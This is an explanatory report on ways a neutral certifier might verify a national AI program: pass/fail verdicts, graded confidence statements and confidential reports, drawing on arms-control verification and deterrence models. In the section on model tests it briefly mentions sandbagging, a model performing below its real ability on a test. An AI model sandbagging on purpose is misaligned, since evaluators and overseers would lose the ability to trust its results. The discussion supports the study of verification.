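# Pass/fail verdicts, graded statements and confidential reports as ways for a neutral body to certify a national AI program

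## What a neutral certifier of an AI program would check and report

To certify a national AI program, a neutral third party (the certifier) would inspect the program of one state (the inspected state) and tell other states (the recipient states) whether the program keeps to limits they have all agreed on. No such certifier appears to exist as of December 2026. A rival can count another country's data centers in satellite photographs, but the photographs do not show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that might one day design weapons. A rival that fears the worst may choose a preventive attack, which is an attack by arms, cyber means or sabotage meant to stop a dangerous capability before it arrives. The inspected state would like to calm that fear without handing over its secrets or a list of targets.

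Most of the evidence on how a certifier would fare comes from neighboring fields, above all arms control, and carries over only in part.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), gives the best-known account of why one state might attack another's AI program. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain a military advantage that no other state can counter. They therefore expect states to disable such projects before completion, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The actions they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of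 training runs, then open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally missile strikes on data centers. They regard missile strikes as probably unnecessary.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state can expect an attack if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk. A harmless program that looks dangerous is therefore about as likely to be attacked as a dangerous one, which is the reason to let somebody check. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. As a speculative option, they suggest that AI systems could inspect on site and issue a "confidentiality-preserving report or simple compliance verdict". They do not choose between the report and the verdict, which are quite different things to receive.

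Researchers disagree about whether such a standoff would be stable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's program and the means to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A certifier could provide some of the missing visibility. This would be useful even if MAIM is a bad policy, because a frightened government might still act on it.

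### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspections could ease fears of hidden arming, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom allow them. An arms control deal has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be detected, and secure enough that the monitoring doesn't give the other side too large a military advantage. These requirements can conflict, because an inspection that confirms a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how best to attack it.

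Their model has two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with war or an arms race. If B stays closed to inspectors, A detects a round of secret arming with probability τ, by spying and satellites alone. A deal that leaves B closed can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

δ is the weight B puts on the future, λ the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, k its cost, and S the surplus both sides gain by avoiding conflict. W is what B could expect from a conflict after arming, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most B could lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the arming succeeds and everyone sees it or because A detects it first. When τ is small, the left-hand side shrinks and a closed deal may become impossible.

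AI looks like a case of small τ, because Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computations without cooperation. B would then have to let inspectors in, which raises the chance of detection but can also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. In some conditions, no degree of openness satisfies both sides.

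Historical evidence suggests that a neutral go-between may not overcome states' objections to inspection. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would exploit the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured the world enough, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while limits on capital ships succeeded because spies could verify them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own.

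The logic of this trade-off carries over to AI, and Harack and colleagues call it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Two differences make the AI case harder. A rival that learns of a better training method can use it, whereas the layout of a missile base is useful mainly for attacking the base. And in Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring may miss cheating but never leads to a false accusation, which no real certifier could guarantee.

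### What a certifier might confirm

A certifier can hope to confirm only facts about the program around the model, and confirming each one places some burden on the inspected state. The certifier could not determine the model's intentions by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes current techniques for understanding those workings as inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party.

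A state might claim that it keeps within a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement of this type, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. To confirm the claim, a certifier would need chip counts, activity logs and probably power readings. A rival could use these to work out the state's total computing capacity and how much of it goes to training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and capacity may reveal other strategic information. The cap also becomes less meaningful over time if better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, which Harack and colleagues assume may happen quickly.

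A claim that there has been *no undeclared large training run* is harder to check, because it covers places the inspected state has not mentioned. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a large run over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. The certifier would then have to inspect small sites as well as large ones, perhaps including those of armies and intelligence agencies. This would also produce a map of the country's computing infrastructure, which an attacker could use almost as a target list.

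To confirm that a model passed agreed tests, the certifier must run it. This reveals what the model can do, including in areas such as hacking, and poor handling could expose the model itself. Confidential computing is a partial remedy. It is a hardware feature that lets a developer and an evaluator run code both have reviewed and learn only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attacker. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which is known as sandbagging, and a pass for one model does not show anything about other models at the same site.

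A certifier might also check the claim that security measures are in place to keep thieves from stealing the model. This means looking for vulnerabilities, and saboteurs could use a list of them. Good security should reassure a rival that worries about terrorists stealing the model, but it may alarm a rival that relies on being able to sabotage the program. Hendrycks and colleagues favor formal understandings not to fortify data centers. The parties would have to agree on whom the program should be secure against, and it is not obvious that they could.

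Little of this is ready to use. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, including special hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. The experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about building verification into chips. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

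### Three forms of report

Suppose a state runs a program called Harrow in four declared data centers and has agreed with its rival to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations. A breach is anything the agreed standard forbids, which here means a run at or above that limit. After three months, the certifier has complete chip logs from three of the centers, but nine days of logs are missing from the fourth. The staff blame a storage failure, and the power readings for those days fit either ordinary customer traffic or part of a forbidden run. Based on all the evidence, the certifier puts the chance of a breach at 10%.

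A pass/fail verdict reduces all of this to whether Harrow meets the standard. If the rules allow up to 15% remaining doubt, Harrow passes and the rival never learns about the nine days. Arms control researchers have tried to build equipment that limits disclosure in this way, using information barriers that measure something secret and release only an agreed answer.

A graded statement conveys some of the certifier's doubt. The certifier might report a 90% probability that Harrow complied, or place Harrow on the second-highest of five levels. The grade expresses how confident the certifier is in its conclusion, which is distinct from the assurance level, or how deeply it checked.

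With a confidential report, named officials in the rival government receive the detailed findings under secrecy rules: the gap in the logs, the power readings, the staff's explanation and the reasoning behind the 10%. They can make their own estimate, perhaps using intelligence about those nine days that the certifier never had. They also learn how large the fourth center is and how heavily it runs.

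That last item is leakage, which is anything a recipient learns about protected facts beyond the answer it was meant to get. Reassurance is the fall in the recipient's estimate of the chance of a breach. If the rival put that chance at 30% before the inspection and accepts the certifier's estimate of 10% afterwards, it has gained 20 percentage points of reassurance.

Sometimes the certifier will be unable to tell whether the program meets the standard. If it uses a graded scale or a confidential report, it may then issue an inconclusive verdict. Under a strict pass/fail scheme, it must either pass or fail the program without enough evidence, or say nothing and leave the rival to guess why.

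### When a recipient attacks

Whether any of this prevents a war depends on what the recipient does with its estimate. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *s* the chance that an attack works, *L* the loss to the recipient if the breach goes on, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. A recipient that waits expects to lose p × L. One that attacks pays C for certain and still suffers L if there is a breach and the attack fails, so it expects to lose C + p × (1 − s) × L. Attacking is the cheaper course when

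p × s × L > C

The attack threshold is the value of p at which the rival does equally well by attacking or waiting, C / (s × L). With C = 20, s = 0.8 and L = 100, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%. At the rival's initial 30%, p × s × L is 24, which is more than C, so it attacks Harrow. At 10%, p × s × L is 8, which is less than C, so the rival waits.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a real government would argue over each one, but they return later as a common yardstick. The threshold moves a good deal when they change:

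| Situation | C | s | L | Attack threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 20 | 0.8 | 100 | 25% |
| Covert cyberattack, cheap but unreliable | 4 | 0.4 | 100 | 10% |
| Base case, but the rival has learned where to aim | 20 | 0.95 | 100 | 21% |
| Rival believes its survival is at stake | 20 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

The third row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A rival that puts the chance of a breach at 22% would wait in the base case, but it would attack if a report showed it where to aim and left its suspicion unchanged. The last row may be the most troubling for certification, because a government that shares Hendrycks and colleagues' view of loss of control as a threat to human survival may have a threshold so low that no realistic inspection could bring its estimate below it.

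The rule is also crude because it treats the decision as a single choice, although a government can often wait a month and look again, and because it leaves out anything the inspected state might do if it saw an attack coming.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments and companies moved toward more openness about AI in the autumn of 2026, but not toward a certifier of this kind.

In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China set up a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, which he described as a move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). After the summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (statements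 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As Bessent described it, each side would send warnings about incidents involving its own models, and the announcements do not provide for an outside inspector.

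The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new name for AI) on September 29. The voluntary accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The findings go to an independent committee of the company's own board, and no foreign government receives them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a financial interest in the matter because he runs a firm that sells such assessments, but a certifier working between hostile states would have to answer the same questions.

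The closest thing to groundwork for a certifier is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. It examines how to turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways of verifying them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes these mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. The abstract does not mention a third party that would report to a rival state, and the paper binds neither government. Finding such a party may be the hardest step, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers hardware verification particularly attractive where it is hard to identify an auditor everyone trusts.

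## The case for a pass/fail verdict

The case for a pass/fail verdict is that it protects the inspected state's secrets, that it makes states more willing to accept inspection, and that a rival deciding whether to attack has no use for further detail.

### Hiding the measurement behind a barrier

The claim about secrecy has the most engineering work to support it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, worked on the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium the two countries had removed from their weapons programs. Some of it was still in the form of weapon parts, and ordinary measurements of such parts reveal details of the weapon's design. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties first looked for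 a measuring method that could not pick up anything secret. They found none, so they decided to take the secret measurements anyway and keep them behind an information barrier.

Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the machine that experts from all three parties designed. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

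1. The machine measures background radiation and known radioactive sources, which confirms that it works.
2. The host (the country that owns the plutonium) places a closed container inside a shielded chamber. The inspectors never see the contents.
3. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container. The gamma rays show whether plutonium is present and in what mix of isotopes, which are heavier and lighter versions of the same element. Together with the neutron count, they also give the mass.
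4. A computer inside the barrier compares these secret results with three thresholds that everyone knows. Is there plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons? Is the mass above the minimum agreed for that site?
5. A one-way link carries a yes or no for each question to a display outside, where a green or red light comes on.

A green light on the isotope question shows inspectors that the ratio is below 0.1, but not whether it is 0.03 or 0.08. Withholding the exact ratio mattered because Russian law classified the exact composition, as Bukharin notes in *Russian and US technology development*.

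The machine has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. The host needs to know that the lights are the only information that gets out. The inspectors need to know that the lights depend on a real measurement. Specialists often call this second need the "authentication problem", as MacArthur notes in *Information Barriers* (2000). Bukharin points out that a host with access to the machine could install a hidden switch to fool the inspectors, while a machine built by the inspecting side could contain a hidden device that collects or transmits secrets.

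The designers tried to satisfy both sides by keeping the machine simple. Its computers have no hard drives and hold secret data only in memory that goes blank when the power goes off. If anyone breaks into the machine during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power. The machine also has an open mode, in which inspectors can compare the raw data from non-secret plutonium with the lights. Apart from the power supply, the measuring equipment has no connection to the circuits that control the mode, so it should work the same way in both.

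On August 16, 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used a machine of this kind on a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, while Russian officials watched. The United States was helping to build a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia, and Congress wanted assurance that the material going there came from weapons. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* lists six properties that the machine checked, including the three from the Trilateral Initiative. The scientists first measured two non-secret samples in open mode, then the pit in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the samples to be measured again in secure mode, to see whether the answers stayed the same. The pit passed, and the visitors learned nothing secret about it. The mass threshold of 500 grams revealed little, because the United States had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain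 at least that much.

The Trilateral Initiative's final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, but by then the Bush and Putin governments had lost interest, and nobody put the scheme into practice. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the parties had not yet agreed how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA supplied a machine, the host might reject it without giving a reason and never return it, so the parties agreed in principle to design, build and test the machines together. American and Russian laboratories later finished a prototype and tested it as late as 2010. The tests satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear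 weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. Information barriers have therefore worked in demonstrations, but no government has relied on one for its security.

Critics object that secrecy makes a bad result hard to interpret. Bukharin warns that yes-or-no answers may make an anomaly difficult or even impossible to resolve. Langner and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem with two early prototypes, which had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because secure mode also hid the diagnostic information. A red light at a real inspection could mean fraud or a faulty detector, and the inspectors could not tell which. The nine days of missing logs at Harrow would have created the same difficulty if a machine had been checking the logs.

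Secrecy also limits what a verdict can cover. Shea explains that the parties decided not to verify that the items were warheads or warhead parts, because this would have raised far greater security concerns. They settled for confirming that the containers held weapons-grade plutonium. A host that knows the thresholds also knows which kinds of cheating will pass. For example, it could remove some of the plutonium from a container and still get a green light, as long as the rest met the threshold.

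In the nuclear design, the barrier keeps the secret from the inspectors themselves. If Harrow's certifier reads the chip logs itself and then announces a pass, the rival learns little, but the certifier's staff know everything in the logs and could leak or sell it. The nuclear evidence therefore supports a pass/fail verdict for AI only if a machine reads the logs.

### Comparing objects without recording the secret

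An information barrier hides data that the machine has already collected. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston propose never collecting that data. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob of this without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob checks that the totals match. He can't work out how many marbles came from the bags because he doesn't know how many were already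 in the buckets. If the bags held different numbers, Alice would have to make one pair of buckets unequal in advance to hide the difference, and Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten.

The nuclear version replaces the bags with a trusted reference warhead and the object under inspection, and the marbles with neutrons that pass through each object and hit a detector. The host secretly loads two detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector then chooses which detector to use with which object. A genuine warhead fills in the negative exactly, leaving a uniform image that contains no information about the design. A host with a fake could load one detector to match it, but there would be only a 50% chance that the inspector paired the two. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

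The best-known account, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), relied on computer calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then demonstrated key parts of the method in an experiment.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories found serious weaknesses in the idea. As Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues report in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), somebody must first establish that the reference warhead is genuine, since otherwise all the objects could be identical empty containers. A failed test also reveals part of the negative, and with it some of the secret design, so the protection is weakest when the two sides are most likely to be in dispute. This could happen even to an honest host if the object was slightly out of position.

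The comparison method doesn't carry over well to AI, because innocent training runs differ widely and there is no reference run to compare them against. Cryptographers can, in principle, give a zero-knowledge proof about any computation, including one that compares a number with a threshold, but the proof may require too much computing. The Sandia panel estimated in 2015 that proving knowledge of a message with a given digital fingerprint could take hours or days, and a large training run has vastly more steps.

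### Persuading states to accept inspection

A certifier can't inform anyone about a program it never inspects. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) use this point in *Coarse Grades* to explain why many certifiers measure quality in detail but publish only a pass. Certification is often voluntary, and a mediocre candidate may prefer no score to a mediocre one. Such a candidate is more likely to apply if a pass puts it in the same group as better candidates.

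In their simplest example, quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each candidate knows its own quality, and applying costs c. A candidate wants the public's estimate of its quality, minus any cost, to be as high as possible. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants to minimize the public's error, which is the average squared difference between true and estimated quality.

Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores, and candidates apply if their quality is at least x. The public assumes that those who stay away have an average quality of x/2. A candidate exactly at x gets x − c by applying and x/2 by staying away, and these are equal when x = 2c. The public knows the quality of everyone above 2c, so the whole error comes from those below:

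∫₀²ᶜ (q − c)² dq = (2/3)c³

Suppose the certifier gives only a pass, with the cutoff at 1/2. The public then rates everyone who passes at 3/4 and everyone else at 1/4. A pass raises the public's rating by 1/2, so everyone above the cutoff applies as long as c is no more than 1/2. The error is 1/48 for any c in that range. Exact scores give an error of (2/3)c³, so pass/fail informs the public better once c exceeds about 0.315.

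| Cost c | Share applying, exact scores | Error, exact scores | Share applying, pass/fail | Error, pass/fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.0007 | 50% | 0.0208 |
| 0.315 | 37% | 0.0208 | 50% | 0.0208 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.0427 | 50% | 0.0208 |

When certification costs 0.4, only the top fifth apply for an exact score, while the top half apply for a pass. The extra participation more than makes up for the less precise results.

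For an AI program, c would mainly reflect the secrets a state risks revealing by admitting inspectors. A state that has trained a model with 95% of the permitted compute might refuse a certifier that would tell its rival the figure but accept one that would report only a pass. The pattern in environmental labels fits the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all 5 mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. They caution that governments may make a label mandatory when quality is easy to measure, which would produce the same pattern.

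However, pass/fail isn't the best scheme even in this example. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that an "honors" scheme, which gives exact scores to the best candidates and a plain pass to the middling ones, has an error of (1/6)c³. At a cost of 0.4 this is about 0.011, roughly half the error of pass/fail. Pass/fail is best in another of their examples, where low quality is more common than high quality and the cost exceeds about 0.41. The model therefore supports coarse verdicts in general more firmly than it supports pass/fail, the coarsest of them.

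The analogy is also imperfect. In the model, a candidate that stays away is only judged to be of low quality, whereas a state that refuses inspection might be attacked. The threat of attack could lead states to accept inspection whatever form the report took. If rivals can demand inspections by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, participation is hardly voluntary, and there is much less reason to use coarse grades.

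Harbaugh and Rasmusen also say that their model is not appropriate where failing on any one attribute means failing overall. The model therefore fits a single cap on training compute, but not an agreement that combines a cap with model tests and security rules. It also assumes that candidates know their own quality, but a government can't be sure of its own because it may not know about every training run in the country. It might decide not to apply for fear of an unexpected fail, which never happens in the model because candidates that would fail don't apply.

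The model understates the case for pass/fail because it assumes that the burden of applying is the same under every scheme. A detailed report would probably reveal more secrets than a pass and so do the inspected state more harm. The model also assumes that the certifier wants to inform the public, but some certifiers choose coarse grades for their own profit.

### Two choices and two messages

The remaining argument is that a rival may need only a pass/fail verdict to make its decision. Suppose it can only attack or wait, and its attack threshold is 25%. A certifier that knew the threshold could replace a long report with "above 25%" or "below 25%", and the rival would act the same way. The report's additional detail would leak secrets without changing the decision.

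This reasoning holds only for a single recipient with a known threshold and no other information. Real recipients have different thresholds and also get information from spies. Suppose that half of the programs that pass have a 2% chance of a breach and the other half have a 14% chance. A recipient told only "pass" would put the chance at the average, 8%. The table shows what different recipients would do if told the exact figure and if told only that the program passed. The recipient in the last row also has intelligence that is five times as likely to turn up if there is a breach as if there isn't. The figures in brackets are its estimates after taking this intelligence into account.

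| Recipient | Told 2% | Told 14% | Told only "pass" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 25% | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Threshold 10% | Waits | Attacks | Waits |
| Threshold 2.5% | Waits | Attacks | Attacks |
| Threshold 25%, with its own intelligence | Waits (9%) | Attacks (45%) | Attacks (30%) |

The sufficiency argument holds fully in the top row. A bare pass is dangerous for the recipient with a threshold of 2.5%, because it also leads to attacks on the safer programs, which the exact figure would have prevented. The same happens to the recipient with its own intelligence. Its threshold is the one the certifier had in mind, but it can't properly combine its evidence with a verdict that doesn't show how strong the certifier's evidence was.

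The recipient with a threshold of 10% attacks a program if it hears 14% but waits if it hears "pass", so the less detailed message prevents an attack. A neutral body could design its verdict rule to have this effect, but it would be withholding information that the recipient would want.

A certifier could tailor a pass/fail verdict to each recipient's threshold only if it knew how much risk each government would tolerate before attacking. Governments have little reason to reveal this, and one might claim to be less tolerant than it is to get a stricter test. Governments also have options between waiting and attacking, such as imposing sanctions or preparing an attack without launching it, and a different level of suspicion might justify each.

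### Yes-or-no checks for AI

Researchers have proposed ways to build something like an information barrier for AI. In the most complete design, by Harack and colleagues, the inspected state's data centers would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. The state would later send the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both sides had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the commitments, so that the state couldn't substitute a cleaner version, and then run the verifying side's tests, which could remain secret from the inspected state. Only the results would leave the building.

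Like the plutonium machine, this design has to satisfy both sides. The commitments are meant to convince the inspectors that the data are genuine, and the jointly secured building to convince the inspected state that its data stay inside.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One is confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already offer. The other is new network equipment that records commitments to all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related method that fingerprints everything crossing the link between a data center's computers and the outside world. A device that does this could send out only hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data change at all. The inspected state could calculate the same hashes itself to check that the device was not sending out anything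 else.

A hash prevents the state from changing its account of the traffic later, but somebody still has to examine the underlying data to see whether the traffic obeyed the rules. An inspector would need only a small random sample. If n randomly chosen checks all come out clean, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules, so 300 clean checks bring the figure below 1%. Sampling traffic suits rules on how a state uses finished models better than a cap on training, because a training run can continue for a long time with little traffic to the outside.

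Most of this has not been built yet. Confidential computing exists, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it needs more research and development before it can reliably show regulators or treaty partners what an AI chip has been doing. The neutral data center is only a proposal, and the network equipment needs further research. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that cheaters could get around both chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

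Authentication may be harder for AI than for plutonium, because the nuclear designers could reduce their computers to very few parts and nobody can do that to a leading AI chip. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished chip of this kind, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. They see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which could use older, simpler chips that the two sides might manufacture together.

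Even perfect equipment would work only for claims that the parties can write as a threshold. Two examples from Baker and colleagues are that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations and that the model scores below Y on a particular risk test. A machine could compare either number with a limit and release only a yes or no. The claim that a country has no undeclared training runs also has a yes-or-no answer, but no single measurement can settle it. Baker and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence to find hidden data centers, and someone has to judge how much to believe each source. Someone also has to judge whether a program's security is adequate, unless the parties reduce that question to a checklist.

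Baker and colleagues also warn that a technical rule may not address the concern behind it. A program could stay below the compute limit and still produce a model that frightens its rival, so a pass would be accurate but not very reassuring. Harack and colleagues leave open whether human inspectors should step in when an automated check gives an ambiguous result. If inspectors do step in, they will need to see some of the data that the barrier is meant to hide.

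## The case for graded statements of confidence

A pass/fail verdict works badly when the evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about an AI program usually will be. Logs go missing, power readings fit more than one explanation, and no inspector can visit every building in a country. If the certifier issues a pass despite a 10% chance of a breach, the rival receives the same verdict as it would at 0.1%. The case for a graded statement is that the certifier should report its doubt, so that each recipient can decide how much doubt to accept.

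### What a recipient can do with a probability

A certifier that states a probability doesn't need to know anybody's attack threshold. If the certifier puts the chance of a breach at Harrow at 10%, a rival with a threshold of 25% waits, knowing that the estimate is 15 points below its threshold. A rival with a threshold of 2.5% is still alarmed, but it knows how large the gap is and can ask for a closer look at the fourth data center.

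A rival can also combine a stated probability with its own intelligence, as it can't properly do with a bare pass:

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing this intelligence if there is a breach ÷ chance of seeing it if there isn't)

A 10% chance of a breach means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the rival has intercepted a message about a "big run" during the nine days with missing logs. If it thinks such a message is twice as likely with a breach as without one, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%, and it waits. If it thinks the message is five times as likely, the odds become 5 to 9, or 36%, and it attacks. The rival will count the message twice if the certifier has already allowed for it, so a graded statement should list the kinds of evidence it is based on.

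Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument that exact scores deter mediocre candidates applies less here, because their scores measure quality, whereas a probability of breach measures the certifier's doubt. A program that uses 95% of its permitted compute and keeps perfect logs could do nearly as well as one that uses 20%, though it might do slightly worse because a small measurement error matters more near the limit.

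### Likelihood, confidence and assurance level

A certifier could grade three different things, and people often run them together.

*Likelihood* is how probable a breach is. For Harrow it is 10%.

*Confidence* is the quality of the evidence behind that figure. Harrow's 10% depends heavily on the staff's story about a storage failure, so new evidence could change it a lot. Suppose engineers can recover the missing logs within a week. The certifier sees one chance in six that the logs will raise the figure to 55% and five chances in six that they will lower it to 1%, which averages out at 10%. Another program might also have a figure of 10%, but with nothing left to inspect that could change it. A rival with a threshold of 2.5% would be inclined to attack either program today. But it has a good reason to wait a week in Harrow's case if the delay does it little harm, because the figure will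 probably fall below its threshold.

*Assurance level* is how deeply the certifier looked. At Harrow, it checked the four declared data centers but did not search for undeclared ones. A deep inspection can end with weak evidence, as Harrow's did, and a shallow one can produce strong evidence, for example if an inspector finds a forbidden run in progress on the first morning.

The assurance level matters most when the news is good. Let *p* be the rival's estimate before the inspection and *d* the chance that the inspection would catch a breach if there were one. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, a clean result changes the estimate to

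p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

If a rival puts the chance of a breach at 30%, a clean result from an inspection that catches one breach in five lowers its estimate only to 26%. A rival whose threshold for attacking is 25% would still attack. If the inspection catches nine breaches in ten, the estimate falls to 4%. A competent certifier would account for this difference in the probability it states, but a recipient can check that only if it knows how thorough the inspection was.

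### Kent's odds and Directive 203

US intelligence analysts have had trouble expressing uncertainty since at least March 1951, when an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was shaken because he had understood something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

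Kent and a colleague tried to fix the meanings. They began with eleven phrases, found that these made sharper distinctions than their evidence could justify, and cut the list to five:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

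The scale has gaps, including one at 15%, the most doubt that the pass rule for Harrow allowed. Kent reserved the word "possible", with no modifier, for something important that might be true but whose odds nobody could estimate. A certifier's inconclusive verdict would serve the same purpose.

Kent's colleagues resisted, some because they thought the precision was bogus, and he gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

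The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, now sets a common rule for them in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015, amended 2022), defines seven degrees of likelihood. The table applies them to the chance of a breach, assuming that recipients hear only the phrase. "Unclear" means that the recipient's attack threshold lies inside the phrase's probability range.

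| Phrase | Range | Threshold 25% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Waits | Waits | Unclear |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Waits | Unclear | Attacks |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unclear | Attacks | Attacks |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Likely | 55–80% | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
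| Almost certain | 95–99% | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

The choice among the top four phrases makes no difference to any of these recipients, while each of the bottom three leaves one of them unsure what to do. A scale made for general intelligence work therefore suits certification poorly. A certifier would need a scale with most of its steps below 25%, or it could give a number instead.

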